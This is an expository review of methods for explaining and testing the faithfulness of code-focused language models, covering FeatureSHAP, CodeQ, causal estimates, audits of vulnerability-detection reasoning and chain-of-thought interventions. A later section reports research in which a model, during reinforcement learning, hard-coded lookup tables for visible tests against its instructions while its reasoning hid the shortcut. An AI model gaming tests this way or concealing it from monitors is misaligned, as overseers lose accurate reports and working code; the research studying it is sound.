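The preprint *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FeatureSHAP, which explains the text of the whole output and needs no access to the model's probabilities. GPT-4.1-mini first splits the prompt into meaningful parts, such as a requirement or a description of the return value. FeatureSHAP then removes different combinations of parts, has the generator write a new program each time, and compares each new program with the original one. It also works for code summarization, where the parts are the statements of a function and the output is a sentence describing that function.

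The comparison supplies the score that a generator lacks. Let v(S) be the similarity between the original program and the one generated from only the parts in S. For a prompt with a set F of n parts, the standard formula for the Shapley value of part i is

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The bracket on the right is the gain in similarity from adding part i to the parts in S. The factorials weight these gains so that φᵢ is the average gain when the parts are added in random order.

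In the example, the name `last` and the instruction to return the final item carry nearly the same information. Leaving aside the third part, suppose that either is enough to reproduce the function, so the similarity v is 1 with one or both and 0.2 with neither. Whichever part is added first raises v by 0.8, and the other adds nothing. Each is added first half the time, so each has a Shapley value of 0.4. Removing one part at a time would give both a score of zero, although the model can't reproduce the function without at least one of them.

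Exact Shapley values require 2ⁿ combinations, or 256 for a prompt with eight parts. Vitale and colleagues set the sampling ratio to zero, which keeps only what they call the essential combinations. For code generation, this left about seven combinations per prompt, according to the journal version (Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). That is roughly enough to leave out each part once, but far too few to average over the possible orders. If the runs were used that way, the scores are closer to one-at-a-time ablation than to Shapley values and have the same trouble with redundant instructions.

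The attributions also depend on how similarity is measured. FeatureSHAP compares programs using CodeBLEU, which combines overlap in text, syntax tree and data flow. Such a measure rates `items[1]` as very close to `items[-1]`, though it returns a different item, and rates `items[len(items) - 1]` as further away, though it returns the same one. Vitale and colleagues considered using test results but rejected them because the original and altered programs may both fail, which would make them look identical. This is a good objection to using a single pass or fail, but it doesn't apply to running both programs on many inputs and counting how often they return the same value, which would measure behaviour even when both programs are wrong.

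The scores also depend on how GPT-4.1-mini splits the prompt. Over ten runs per prompt, the most common split appeared 86% of the time on average, but only 20% of the time for the least stable prompts. A different split changes which parts are scored, so part of an explanation can change even if the generator stays the same.

### Can it recognise an irrelevant sentence?

To test FeatureSHAP, Vitale and colleagues inserted irrelevant text into prompts and checked that it received a score near zero. In one experiment, the text was a nonsensical sentence, such as one about zebras navigating caves by sonar. In a harder one, it was part of another task from the same benchmark. They kept only the cases where the generator's output stayed the same character for character, so that the inserted text could be called irrelevant.

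The table gives the average score of the inserted text in the harder experiment; lower is better. The scores of all the parts in a prompt add up to 1. TokenSHAP is an earlier method that removes single tokens. For the GPT-5-mini column, that model read the prompt and the output and directly rated the importance of each part.

| Task and generator | FeatureSHAP | TokenSHAP | GPT-5-mini | Random scores |
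|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 0.009 | 0.067 | 0.028 | 0.157 |
| Generation, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.018 | 0.096 | 0.022 | 0.170 |
| Generation, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.018 | 0.098 | 0.025 | 0.146 |
| Generation, GPT-4.1-nano | 0.025 | 0.107 | 0.014 | 0.163 |
| Summarization, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 0.034 | 0.060 | 0.025 | 0.163 |
| Summarization, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.019 | 0.056 | 0.026 | 0.180 |
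| Summarization, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.017 | 0.049 | 0.022 | 0.166 |
| Summarization, GPT-4.1-nano | 0.035 | 0.123 | 0.031 | 0.190 |

FeatureSHAP easily beat random scores, with a median of zero in every setting, but how the researchers selected cases guarantees part of this result. They kept a case only if the output was the same with and without the inserted text, and FeatureSHAP makes this same comparison among others. A method that removed one part at a time would find no change when it removed the inserted text, so it would pass automatically. For a full Shapley value, the guarantee covers only the comparison in which all the other parts are present, which has a weight of 1/n, where n is the number of parts.

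The same selection puts TokenSHAP at a disadvantage. TokenSHAP removes single words, and nobody checked that the output stays the same when the inserted sentence is missing one word. Some of its higher scores could therefore accurately reflect how the output changed when those words were removed.

GPT-5-mini never ran the generator on an altered prompt, so it had no evidence of what the generator relied on. It could still identify an instruction from another task as out of place, and its average was lower than FeatureSHAP's in three of the eight settings. Vitale and colleagues similarly note that GPT-5-mini can identify the inserted text from its meaning alone. If a method can score this well without observing the generator, a good score is weak evidence of faithfulness.

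The discarded cases would have made a harder test. For GPT-4.1-nano, the nonsense experiment kept 127 of the benchmark's 1,140 programming tasks. About 13% were excluded for having too many parts, and in the remaining tasks, more than 800, the output changed by at least one character. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. In the other cases, a sentence about zebras did affect the program's text, so a faithful explanation would have to attribute some of the output to it.

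According to the abstract, FeatureSHAP has higher fidelity than the baselines, but the only measurements supporting this are these scores for irrelevant text. Vitale and colleagues call a low score for irrelevant text necessary but not sufficient. A further test would remove the highest-scoring parts together and compare the effect with that of removing random parts of the same length. Removing the parts one at a time would partly repeat the calculation that produced the scores.

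### Asking people whether it is faithful

Vitale and colleagues also showed six FeatureSHAP explanations to 37 people recruited through their academic contacts. Seven worked in industry and 26 were doctoral or master's students. The median rating was 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and usefulness, although one code generation example had a median of 3 for faithfulness.

The faithfulness question was whether the most strongly highlighted parts were also the most important ones behind the model's output. The participants saw the input, the output and the highlights, but not what the model would have written from a different input, so they could only judge whether the highlights seemed reasonable. For example, the model summarised a function called `create_instance` as creating a compute instance and waiting for the operation to finish. FeatureSHAP gave 45.53% of the credit to the line with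 the function's name and none to a line that reads the operation's name from a response. These highlights seem reasonable, but they would seem equally reasonable if the model had worked out the summary from the function's body.

The ratings therefore measure plausibility, but the comments are useful evidence of how people would use such a tool. One participant said the highlighting would lead them to rewrite the prompt. Another worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well and ignored the others. This is a real danger, because one neglected requirement can make the whole program wrong.

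### From single tokens to kinds of code

FeatureSHAP explains one output at a time. CodeQ combines explanations of many individual tokens to find out which kinds of code a generator relies on in general (Khati, Velasco and colleagues, 2026, *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs*).

For each token the model generated, CodeQ looks for a small set of earlier tokens that is enough to produce the same prediction. It starts with nothing and repeatedly adds the token that most raises the probability of the target:

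rₖ₊₁ = rₖ ∪ {the token j that maximises P(target | rₖ ∪ {j})}

In one example, the model predicted `else`, and CodeQ selected tokens including `if`, `self`, `context`, an equals sign and a line break. CodeQ then assigns each token to a category such as loops, punctuation or identifiers, using a parser for code and a language toolkit for ordinary words, and adds up the results. Khati and colleagues did this for 400 prompts, with 30 samples each, on codeparrot-small, a 110-million-parameter Python model. They also studied BART-large, a 400-million-parameter model they trained to write Java tests. The method under test had the most influence on the tests BART-large wrote, as it should.

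Most sets of isolated tokens look nothing like normal code, so the researchers first trained codeparrot-small for another 60,000 steps on inputs with random tokens missing. This makes its predictions from fragments more reliable, but the explanations then describe the retrained model rather than the original, as they do when a detector is retrained before an ablation test.

Khati and colleagues call these rationales faithful by design because they preserve the prediction. As with SIVAND's fragments, preserving the prediction shows that the selected tokens are sufficient, but not that the model relied on them when it had the whole prompt. The greedy search can also miss a smaller sufficient set, because it never removes a token it has added.

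### Does lower entropy mean a better explanation?

Khati and colleagues use Shannon entropy to support moving from tokens to categories. This measures how unpredictable a distribution is, in bits, as H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ are the probabilities of the outcomes. The four sets of prompts differed in how much code and documentation they contained.

| Prompt contents | Tokens (bits) | Categories (bits) | Change |
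|---|---|---|---|
| Signature and part of the body | 18.18 | 9.74 | −46.4% |
| Documentation, signature and body | 20.83 | 9.95 | −52.2% |
| Documentation and signature | 20.89 | 9.98 | −52.2% |
| Documentation only | 19.82 | 9.93 | −49.9% |

The abstract reports a reduction of over 50%, which is true of two of the four sets. Khati and colleagues take this reduction as evidence that the categories capture real patterns in the model's reasoning.

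But almost any grouping lowers entropy. If four tokens, `(`, `)`, `if` and `while`, are equally common, their entropy is 2 bits. Putting the brackets in one category and the keywords in another reduces it to 1 bit. So does putting `(` with `if` and `)` with `while`, which makes no sense. In general, if each token belongs to one category,

H(tokens) = H(categories) + H(tokens | categories)

and the last term can't be negative. The entropy of the categories depends only on how often each one occurs, so meaningless categories with the same totals would give exactly the same reduction.

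It is also unclear what the second column measures. The paper's results list 30 categories, and a distribution over 30 outcomes can't have an entropy above 4.91 bits. A value of 9.98 bits needs at least 1,000 outcomes.

Even a correct calculation would not measure faithfulness. An explainer that attributed every prediction to the first token of the prompt would have an entropy of almost zero. Fewer categories may well make an explanation easier to read, but a separate test is needed to show whether the model relied on them, such as altering all the loop keywords in a prompt and measuring the effect on the output.

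The main finding about codeparrot-small is that it relies more on shallow cues such as indentation than on program logic. The result tables have no entry for indentation, so its role can't be checked against them. For prompts made of a signature and part of a body, the tables show that punctuation appeared in rationales about 36,600 times per trial, compared with 328 for conditionals and 261 for loops. The largest category was "errors", with 180,000, which presumably contains code that the parser couldn't interpret.

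These counts need to be compared with how often each kind of token occurs in the prompts. A function may contain dozens of brackets and commas but only one `for`, so punctuation would dominate even if CodeQ picked tokens at random. The median probabilities associated with each category, given in the same table, are in the reverse order, at 0.092 for loops, 0.070 for conditionals and 0.058 for punctuation. The model may still depend too much on surface features, as many code models do, but raw counts don't show that it does.

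### Average causal effects

Palacio and colleagues took a different approach to general explanations in *Toward a Theory of Causation for Interpreting Neural Code Models* (2024). Their method, do_code, estimates how much a property of the code, called the treatment, changes a model's predictions on average. It uses the statistical methods that epidemiologists use when they can't run an experiment. The treatment might be whether the code contains a bug or has comments, and the outcome is a measure of how well the model predicts the code.

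But functions with comments also differ from functions without them in other ways. Suppose a model gives the correct next token an average probability of 0.7 in long functions and 0.5 in short ones, whether or not they have comments. If 80% of the commented functions are long and 20% of the others are, the averages are 0.66 and 0.54. Comments seem to raise the probability by 0.12, but the whole difference comes from length. Length is a confounder, meaning that it affects both the chance of receiving the treatment (here, comments) and the outcome.

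The standard remedy is to compare like with like. For a treatment T, an outcome Y and confounders Z, the average treatment effect is

ATE = Σ_z P(z) × (E[Y | T = 1, z] − E[Y | T = 0, z])

This compares commented and uncommented functions of the same length, then averages over all lengths. In the example, the effect is correctly zero.

Refutation tests then check whether the estimate is stable. One replaces the treatment with a random label, which should make the effect disappear. Another adds a random variable as if it were a confounder, which should change nothing, and a third repeats the calculation on a subset of the data. Failing a test shows that the estimate is unreliable, but an estimate can pass all three and still be wrong because the tests can't detect a confounder that the researchers didn't measure.

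Palacio and colleagues applied do_code to ten models and found them sensitive to changes in syntax. In a related study, *Benchmarking Causal Study to Interpret Large Language Models for Source Code* (2023), Rodriguez-Cardenas, Palacio and colleagues varied the prompts given to ChatGPT. They treated prompt size as one of the confounders and estimated that prompt content improved ChatGPT's performance by about 3% on average.

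An estimate like this depends most on the assumption that the researchers have measured every important confounder. It also needs both commented and uncommented functions at every length, so that functions of the same length can be compared. With a language model, researchers can often avoid both problems by making the change themselves, for instance by deleting a function's comments and running the model on both versions. The two versions then have the same programmer, project and task, though the one without comments is also shorter.

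Even a well-estimated average effect doesn't explain the model's behavior on a particular program. If comments help the model on half of all functions and hurt it equally on the other half, their average effect is zero, even though the model relies on them every time.

### Do generators attend to what programmers attend to?

Several studies compare a generator's attributions with the words or code that people consider important. The best known is *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers When Generating Code?* (Kou et al., 2024). It used 1,138 programming tasks from the HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks, for which programmers had marked the important words in each description. Kou and colleagues calculated attributions for six models, including GPT-4, using methods based on attention weights, gradients and changes to the input. The models' attributions consistently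 differed from the programmers' choices. In a separate study, 22 raters tended to prefer attributions calculated by changing the input.

The models are now several generations old, so the amount of disagreement is mainly of historical interest, but interpreting such disagreement poses the same problem for newer models.

CodeQ's study found a similar mismatch. Its 37 participants, 22 students and 15 researchers, looked at ten outputs, eight of which were wrong, and identified the tokens they thought responsible. Khati and colleagues compared these tokens with CodeQ's rationales using Jaccard similarity, the same calculation as the intersection over union used for vulnerable lines. The average was 0.074 for Python completions and 0.306 for Java tests. For comparison, two sets of seven tokens that share only one have a similarity of 1/13, or 0.077. After seeing the rationales, 53.6% of the participants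 agreed with those for Python and 62% with those for Java, which suggests that many people accept explanations they would not have given themselves.

Khati and colleagues interpret the low similarity as a gap between human and model reasoning. It could equally come from an explainer that picked the wrong tokens, or from programmers and the explainer correctly answering different questions. A programmer asked why the model wrote `return items[-1]` would probably mark "final item", while CodeQ might return the function's name because the name alone is enough for the model to produce that line. Both answers would be correct, and the model may have used both the phrase and the name.

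For the same reason, a mismatch with programmers isn't evidence that an attribution is unfaithful. If a generator ignores the description and uses the function's name to reproduce a memorised solution, a faithful attribution has to highlight the name. Choosing the attribution method that agrees best with programmers would favour methods that hide this behaviour. The raters' preference in Kou and colleagues' study therefore suggests that people will like explanations made by changing the input, but not that those explanations are more accurate.

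When a programmer and an attribution disagree about which words in a task description matter, a researcher can test both selections by rerunning the generator. The researcher replaces the words that only the programmer marked, then separately the words that only the attribution marked, and compares how often each replacement changes what the generated program does. If replacing the attribution's words changes it more often, the disagreement reflects the generator's behavior, but if replacing the programmer's words does, the attribution missed something the generator relied on.

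In *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?* (2024), Li and colleagues studied code summarisation by recording where programmers looked instead of asking them. They compared how often and how long programmers looked at each part of a function with SHAP scores for language models summarising code, and found no statistically significant relationship. Eye movements are an imperfect measure of importance, since people also look longer at code that is hard to read. However, models whose focus was closer to the programmers' did not seem to write better summaries, which weakens the case for treating human attention as the standard for models.

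## Checking the reasoning that language models write about code

Programmers who ask a language model to review code usually see written reasoning rather than an attribution. The reasoning is typically a few paragraphs that name a flaw, locate it and describe how an attacker could exploit it. Researchers check it in two ways. An audit compares the reasoning with the code, which tests whether it is correct but not whether it is faithful. An intervention tests faithfulness by changing the reasoning or the code and running the model again, to find out whether the reasoning drove the answer or reported what did.

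### Right verdict, wrong cause

Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly flagged a C function in which a call to `strncpy` reads out of bounds. But it attributed the flaw to a later call to `sprintf` and described the use of `strncpy` as good practice. A developer who followed the model's explanation would probably fix the wrong line.

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Beyond True or False* and measure how often such cases occur. To establish the real cause of each vulnerability, they had GPT-5 write a diagnosis from the CVE entry, the fix and the developers' discussions. Experts verified 114 of these diagnoses. Pairing each vulnerable function with its patched version gave 228 functions. Ten models judged every function under two prompts, one with only the code and its context and one that also named the type of weakness to look for. GPT-5 then compared the root cause in each of the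 4,560 answers with the verified diagnosis.

Of the 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) came with the wrong root cause. The share was 34.6% with the basic prompt and 26.1% when the prompt named the weakness. GPT-5 judged whether the root causes matched, and experts who reviewed 400 of its decisions disagreed with 9% of the mismatches and 1.5% of the matches. If those rates hold for the correct verdicts, the overall share would fall only to about 28.6%. GPT-5 compared only root causes, so an answer that named the right one could still contain false steps.

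The models were right only 52.5% of the time on a balanced set of functions. A model that is nearly guessing will often be right by luck, and its reasoning is then likely to be wrong. The correct verdicts also include patched functions that a model called safe, and it's less clear what a wrong root cause means for those. The ten models range from Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro down to GPT-3.5 and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, so the average describes no model in current use. Stronger models have the problem too, as Grok-4's share with the basic prompt was 30.5%.

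Lu and colleagues also changed code without changing the bug. They took 100 small programs from a synthetic test suite and removed comments and names that revealed the answer. They then made changes such as renaming variables and inserting dead code, but left the lines that caused the bug alone. They measured performance with an F1 score that counts a detection only if the model identifies the right root cause. With the basic prompt, the average score fell from 53.5 to 26.8, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 69.1 to 22.9. Naming the weakness in the prompt limited the average fall to 14.5 points.

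This experiment comes closer to testing faithfulness. If renaming a variable changes a model's answer, an explanation of the original answer that mentions only the bug is incomplete. But dead code also makes a program harder to follow, which may account for part of the fall.

The researchers sorted the faulty reasoning into twelve kinds of error, in four groups: looking at the wrong part of the code, misunderstanding what the code does, drawing faulty inferences, and inventing or padding. Misunderstandings and faulty inferences were the most common in every model. The models often argued for a vulnerability while ignoring a check that already prevents it. They invented variables and calls less often, so Lu and colleagues call them largely "faithful" to the code. Other papers in this literature use the word in different senses.

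### Making each step cite the last

As a remedy, Lu and colleagues propose DAGVUL, which trains a model to write its reasoning as a directed acyclic graph, where each step may depend only on earlier ones. Some steps state facts visible in the code. Others are inferences, which must cite the steps they use and name the kind of analysis, such as following data through the program. The last steps state either a confirmed vulnerability or a reason the code is safe. For `parse_header`, step 1 might state that `field` holds 16 bytes and step 2 that `strcpy` copies without a limit. Step 3 might then infer from both that a long input overflows the array.

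The researchers fine-tuned two models with 8 billion parameters on 8,157 graphs written by DeepSeek-R1. They then used reinforcement learning with two rewards, one for graphs in which every path ends in a conclusion and one for conclusions that DeepSeek-R1 judged correct. On 114 functions from another dataset, Qwen3-8B's reasoning F1 rose to 71.0, from 65.7 with an ordinary chain of thought. Asking the untrained model for a graph had lowered its score to 60.4, so the gain came from the training rather than the format. When the prompt named the weakness, the other model scored 78.9, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 76.1 at its best. When the prompt didn't name the weakness, Claude scored 74.6, ahead of both models. These gaps of a few points are not very reliable, because the test had only 114 functions.

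Neither reward tests whether the model reached its verdict by following the steps. A model could decide on "vulnerable" because of a function's name and then write a well-formed graph that ends in that verdict. The graph would make this easier to detect, though, because each step lists what it depends on. If step 3 really depends on step 1, changing 16 bytes to 1,600 in step 1 should change what the model writes in step 3.

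### Records that a program can check

An audit like Lu and colleagues' needs a verified diagnosis, which nobody has for new code. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) presents VERA, a tool that checks only whether the reasoning matches the code and is consistent with itself. Here is a simplified version of the paper's main example.

```c
1  void evict(cache_t *c, int key) {
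2      entry_t *e = find(c, key);
3      if (!e) return;
4      unlink_key(c, key);        /* removes entry e */
5      if (--e->refs == 0) {
6          free(e->name);
7          free(e);
8      }
9      log_eviction(key, e->name);
10 }
```

The comment on line 4 is out of date, because `unlink_key` only removes the key from an index. The bug is a use-after-free in which lines 6 and 7 release the memory when the last reference disappears, and line 9 then reads it. A language model correctly reported a use-after-free, but it relied on the comment and wrongly explained that line 4 releases `e` and line 5 then uses it. A second language model, acting as a judge, accepted the explanation.

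VERA has the model fill in a structured record instead of writing prose. The record lists the relevant pointers and memory operations, then each change in a pointer's state (null, allocated or freed) along each path through the function, then a finding for each type of weakness, and last the verdict. A use-after-free is any access to a pointer in the freed state. The mistaken explanation then looks like this:

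| Operation | In the model's record | In the code |
|---|---|---|
| `find` on line 2 | `e` becomes allocated | the same |
| `unlink_key` on line 4 | `e` becomes freed | `e` stays allocated |
| `e->refs` on line 5 | use of freed memory | valid access |
| `free` on lines 6 and 7 | missing | `e->name` and `e` become freed |
| `e->name` on line 9 | missing | use of freed memory |

Eight checks look for errors in such records. Most are ordinary programs that parse the code, and VERA uses a language model only for checks that must interpret meaning. In the example, one check finds the missing operations, another rejects the change of state on line 4 because that line doesn't release memory, and a third flags the assumption about `unlink_key`.

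Hu and colleagues tested the checks by planting errors in records, for instance by deleting a step or reversing the verdict. The checks for undeclared paths, wrong changes of state and inconsistent verdicts caught every planted error. The check for missing variables and operations caught 53% to 68%, depending on the type of weakness. With two of the three judge models, only 20% to 55% were caught by the check for unsupported assumptions, which caused the mistake in `evict`. The planted errors closely match what the checks look for, so the perfect scores mainly show that those checks work as designed.

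Hu and colleagues then ran VERA on real records from six models. The table gives the share of records that failed each check.

| Check | Correct verdicts | Incorrect verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Variables and operations | 51% | 48% |
| Declared paths | 23% | 22% |
| Complete trace | 31% | 31% |
| Changes of state | 39% | 39% |
| Verdict consistent with the record | 64% | 59% |

They conclude that models are often right for the wrong reasons. The table also fits two other explanations. Many of the flaws, such as a pointer missing from a list, may be too minor to affect a verdict. Or the models may not derive their verdicts from the records at all, in which case errors in the records would make no difference.

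The last row bears most directly on faithfulness. In one record, a model set a pointer to null, dereferenced it in the next step, and then reported no null-pointer weakness. Those steps, as written, can't be how the model reached that conclusion. This check also fails records for lesser faults, such as a finding without all the steps it requires, so 64% isn't the rate of outright contradiction.

Some of the paper's other figures are weaker. The abstract states that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but this number doesn't appear in the detailed results. The nearest figure comes from an audit in which two experts found that 61% of Sonnet 5's claims from outside the code, such as citations of known vulnerabilities, were wrong. The other three models in the audit hardly ever made such claims. The abstract also reports that language-model judges missed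 87% of the errors VERA found. This figure counts all of VERA's findings as real errors, and the judges read free-form reasoning, not the records that VERA checked.

### Why another study found almost no errors

In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, 875 of 986 explanations (89%) received full marks for both correctness and completeness, and 94% received full marks for correctness. These high scores are hard to reconcile with models naming the wrong cause in 30% of their correct verdicts.

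The samples explain part of the difference. Every function in the study was vulnerable, so no model could raise a false alarm. In Hu and colleagues' audit of 64 pairs of functions, four models flagged both the vulnerable and the patched version in 33% to 58% of pairs. If the rater had also seen patched functions, some explanations would have described bugs that no longer existed. The sample also seems to leave out many failures. GPT-4.1 Mini missed 24% of the vulnerable functions when it saw only their code, but just 6.8% of its explanations scored zero for correctness. The paper describes the ratings as covering detected vulnerabilities, which may explain the gap.

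The models were also newer than most of those that Lu and colleagues tested, but that can't be the whole explanation. Hu and colleagues audited GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 5, which are newer still, and these named the correct type of weakness for only 13% to 16% of the vulnerable functions. Those functions may have been unusually hard, because they all contained use-after-free bugs, which often depend on what other functions do.

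The two studies also used different raters. In one, a single practitioner scored all 986 explanations with the published description of each vulnerability at hand. In the other, GPT-5 had instructions to reject any explanation that named the wrong variable, left out an essential link or stayed generic. The practitioner's rubric also required the right root cause for full marks, but someone who already knows the answer can easily read it into a vague explanation. To find out how much this matters, both raters would have to score the same explanations.

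### False but faithful, true but unfaithful

Even a perfect audit would not settle whether an explanation is faithful. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that a model can give a wrong answer along with an explanation that faithfully describes how it got there. When the answer is right, an explanation that is wrong about the code can still be faithful too. If the outdated comment in `evict` led the model to flag the function, the model's explanation of line 4 is false about the code but faithful to the model. A researcher could test this by deleting the comment and running the model again. If the model no longer flags the function, the explanation was at least partly faithful.

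Conversely, if a model flags every function containing a `free` but gives a correct account of lines 6, 7 and 9, that account would pass an audit even though it is unfaithful.

Sonnet 5 flagged both versions of a function from the Linux kernel and cited a known vulnerability that, according to Hu and colleagues, was a different kind of defect. The citation is wrong about the code, but it may be the most faithful part of the explanation if the model flagged the function because it recognised it from its training data.

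### Changing the reasoning

When a model writes its reasoning before its answer, researchers can alter the reasoning and check whether the answer changes to match. Suppose a model writes this about `parse_header`: "`field` holds 16 bytes. `strcpy` does not limit the copy. A long input therefore overflows the array." It then answers "vulnerable".

A researcher can delete all three sentences and ask for the answer directly. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the reasoning to reach it. Cutting the text off after each sentence shows the point beyond which the reasoning no longer changes the answer. The researcher can also replace the second sentence with "This copy stops after 16 bytes", remove the third, and let the model continue. If it still answers "vulnerable", either the answer didn't depend on the claim about `strcpy`, or the model checked the altered claim against the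 code and ignored it. Because the code is still in the prompt, this test can't always distinguish these two explanations.

If the answer does change, the reasoning influenced it, but that doesn't mean the reasoning is complete. The model may rely on the three sentences and also on the function's name, which they don't mention. Only changing the name would reveal that. And none of these edits works on an explanation written after the answer, so there the researcher has to edit the code that the explanation mentions. (Some detectors take a separately written explanation as input, and the same edits can test those.)

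Neither Lu and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues altered a model's reasoning to see whether its verdict changed. This would be easy to test with VERA, because the tool that plants errors in records already exists. A researcher could return the altered record to the model without the verdict, instead of passing it to a judge, and ask for a new verdict. If deleting steps and reversing changes of state in the record didn't affect the model's verdicts, that would show that the records don't drive them. The table of error rates is only suggestive evidence of this.

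Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, give a more formal version of these tests. With P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer, they set three requirements:

- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low, meaning that someone who read only the reasoning could predict the answer. (This is unrelated to the ablation score of the same name.)
- Completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, meaning that for a reader who has the reasoning, the prompt adds no further information about the answer.
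- Necessity: changing C changes A.

In the example, reasoning that mentions only the copy fails completeness if the function's name also affects the answer.

One of their experiments shows how to compare the two routes to an answer. They trained a small model on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. They then changed the guess either in the prompt or in the model's reasoning, measured how far each change shifted the probabilities of the answers, and calculated

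(shift from reasoning − shift from prompt) / (shift from reasoning + shift from prompt)

If changing the reasoning shifts the answer by 0.6 and changing the prompt shifts it by 0.2, the score is 0.5. Ordinary reinforcement learning pushed the score below zero, which means the model increasingly took its guess directly from the prompt rather than from its reasoning. A similar test for a vulnerability detector could change the size of an array in the code and, separately, in the reasoning.

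Jia and colleagues also propose measures that don't require a planted guess. One blocks the model's access to its own reasoning and records how much the answer changes. Another uses gradients to estimate what share of the answer's sensitivity comes from the reasoning. They tested these on two models that had changed their answers because of a hint. One model's reasoning acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time and the other's 54.3%. The gradient measure ranked the first model as more faithful, as expected, but the blocking measure reversed the order. A random ranking of two models would be right half the time, so this is weak evidence for the gradient measure. The reversed ranking is still evidence against using the effect of removing the reasoning as a measure of faithfulness by itself.

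### A lookup table that the reasoning leaves out

Jia and colleagues also studied code generation. They gave Gemma3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, buggy programs with tests and had it write repaired versions. During reinforcement learning, the model earned a reward if its new program passed the tests it could see. It could therefore earn the reward without fixing anything, by writing a lookup table that returns the expected output for each visible test.

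The model learned to do this. Its programs soon passed nearly all the visible tests, while their pass rate on hidden tests levelled off at around 32%. In one example, the task was to find a small pattern in a grid. The model's reasoning described generic problems such as empty input and invalid formats, but its program hard-coded the right answer to each of the eight visible tests, which the prompt had specifically told it not to do.

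To measure how often the reasoning disclosed the trick, the researchers took all the programs that used a lookup table and counted how many had lookup code in the reasoning as well. After ordinary reinforcement learning, almost none did. They compared this with four models trained on the same task with a modified update step, all meant to weaken the direct route from prompt to answer:

- Update mask: while calculating the update, the tokens of the answer can't attend to the prompt.
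- Gradient mask: they can attend to it, but the training signal can't strengthen that connection.
- CoT Gradient: only the positions in the reasoning contribute directly to changes in the model's weights.
- FACT: the update adds small, harmful disturbances to the model's representation of the prompt, so that the model learns to depend on it less.

The gradient mask did not change how often lookup code appeared in the reasoning, but the other three methods made it appear far more often, most consistently with CoT Gradient. The pattern was the same when a language model judged whether the reasoning revealed the shortcut, and when the experiment was repeated with a 12-billion-parameter model. None of the four methods stopped the model from using the shortcut.

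This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce reasoning that omits how a program gets its reward. The improved reasoning is harder to interpret. In the published examples, it contains a draft of the cheating program, which the answer then repeats, rather than a stated plan to cheat. CoT Gradient lets the model learn mainly through its reasoning, so a trick learned that way would be likely to appear there. A monitor could detect the cheating from the draft, but here it could also find the lookup table in the program itself. The method would be more valuable for shortcuts that are hard to see in the finished code.

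### Predicting what the model will do next

The test in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, in which an observer predicts a model's answer to a similar question with and without the explanation, doesn't alter any reasoning. The paper applies it to 18 models. Other language models act as observers, and they see the original answer either way. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

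gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer correctly predicts 70 of 100 answers without explanations and 79 with them, the explanations added 9 correct predictions out of a possible 30, so the score is 0.3. A score of zero means the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means they misled the observer.

The 7,000 pairs of questions concern health, business and ethics, and differ in at most two details, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. Both questions in a pair come from real datasets, which avoids strange inputs. Averaged over five observers, the gains ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger, so the benefit doesn't come only from general knowledge about the task. But about 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, left all five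 observers with the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation cited a preference for not intervening, but it chose to swerve when the men and women changed places.

Researchers could run the same test on code. For `parse_header`, the similar inputs could include the renamed and repaired versions and other functions that copy text into an array. If the detector, like the one Huang and colleagues fine-tuned, still flags most patched functions, an explanation that blames the unchecked copy would usually mislead the observer about the detector's output on the repaired version.

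The result would depend heavily on which inputs the researcher chose. If they were all renamed copies and names didn't affect the detector's output, an observer could predict nearly every answer without an explanation, so explanations could barely improve the predictions. Counting changed details also works less well for code than for patient records, because changing one character can remove a bug while rewriting ten lines can leave it intact. Pairs of vulnerable and patched functions, together with edits that don't affect behaviour, would probably be a better starting point.

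### When the same input gives different answers

All of these tests compare a model's answers to two inputs, but a language model can give different answers and explanations to the same input. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a single run therefore can't be definitive evidence about faithfulness. If a model flags `parse_header` but not the renamed version, it might also have failed to flag the original on a second run.

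They call on evaluators to account for this variation but don't lay out a procedure. One obvious approach is to run each version many times. If the model flags the original in 14 of 20 runs and the renamed version in 12, the difference could easily be due to chance. Counts of 19 and 3 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. When the verdict is a single word, a researcher with access to the model's token probabilities can read off the probability of "vulnerable" after a given piece of reasoning, without repeated runs.

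A researcher testing one particular explanation should hold its text fixed and repeatedly sample only the verdict that follows. Testing a model's explanations in general requires new reasoning in each run, because the model may reach the same verdict in different ways. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* set the models' temperature, which controls how random their output is, to zero. This makes results easier to reproduce but samples only one of the explanations a model might give.

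Herrewijnen and colleagues also object that trivial edits, such as removing a comma, can change an answer, and repetition doesn't address this. A drop from 19 flags to 3 after renaming the function might only mean that the model reacts to any change. A control edit, like the random deletions in ablation tests, can check for this. If adding a blank line or renaming an unimportant variable leaves the count at about 18, the drop from 19 to 3 came from the function's name.

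## Intervening inside the model

Running a detector on edited code can show that its verdict depends on the edited part, but not how the model gets from that part to the verdict. The edited code may also fall outside the model's training distribution. Researchers who have the model's weights can instead leave the code unchanged and alter part of the model's computation, which tests whether the verdict on a realistic input depends on that part of the computation.

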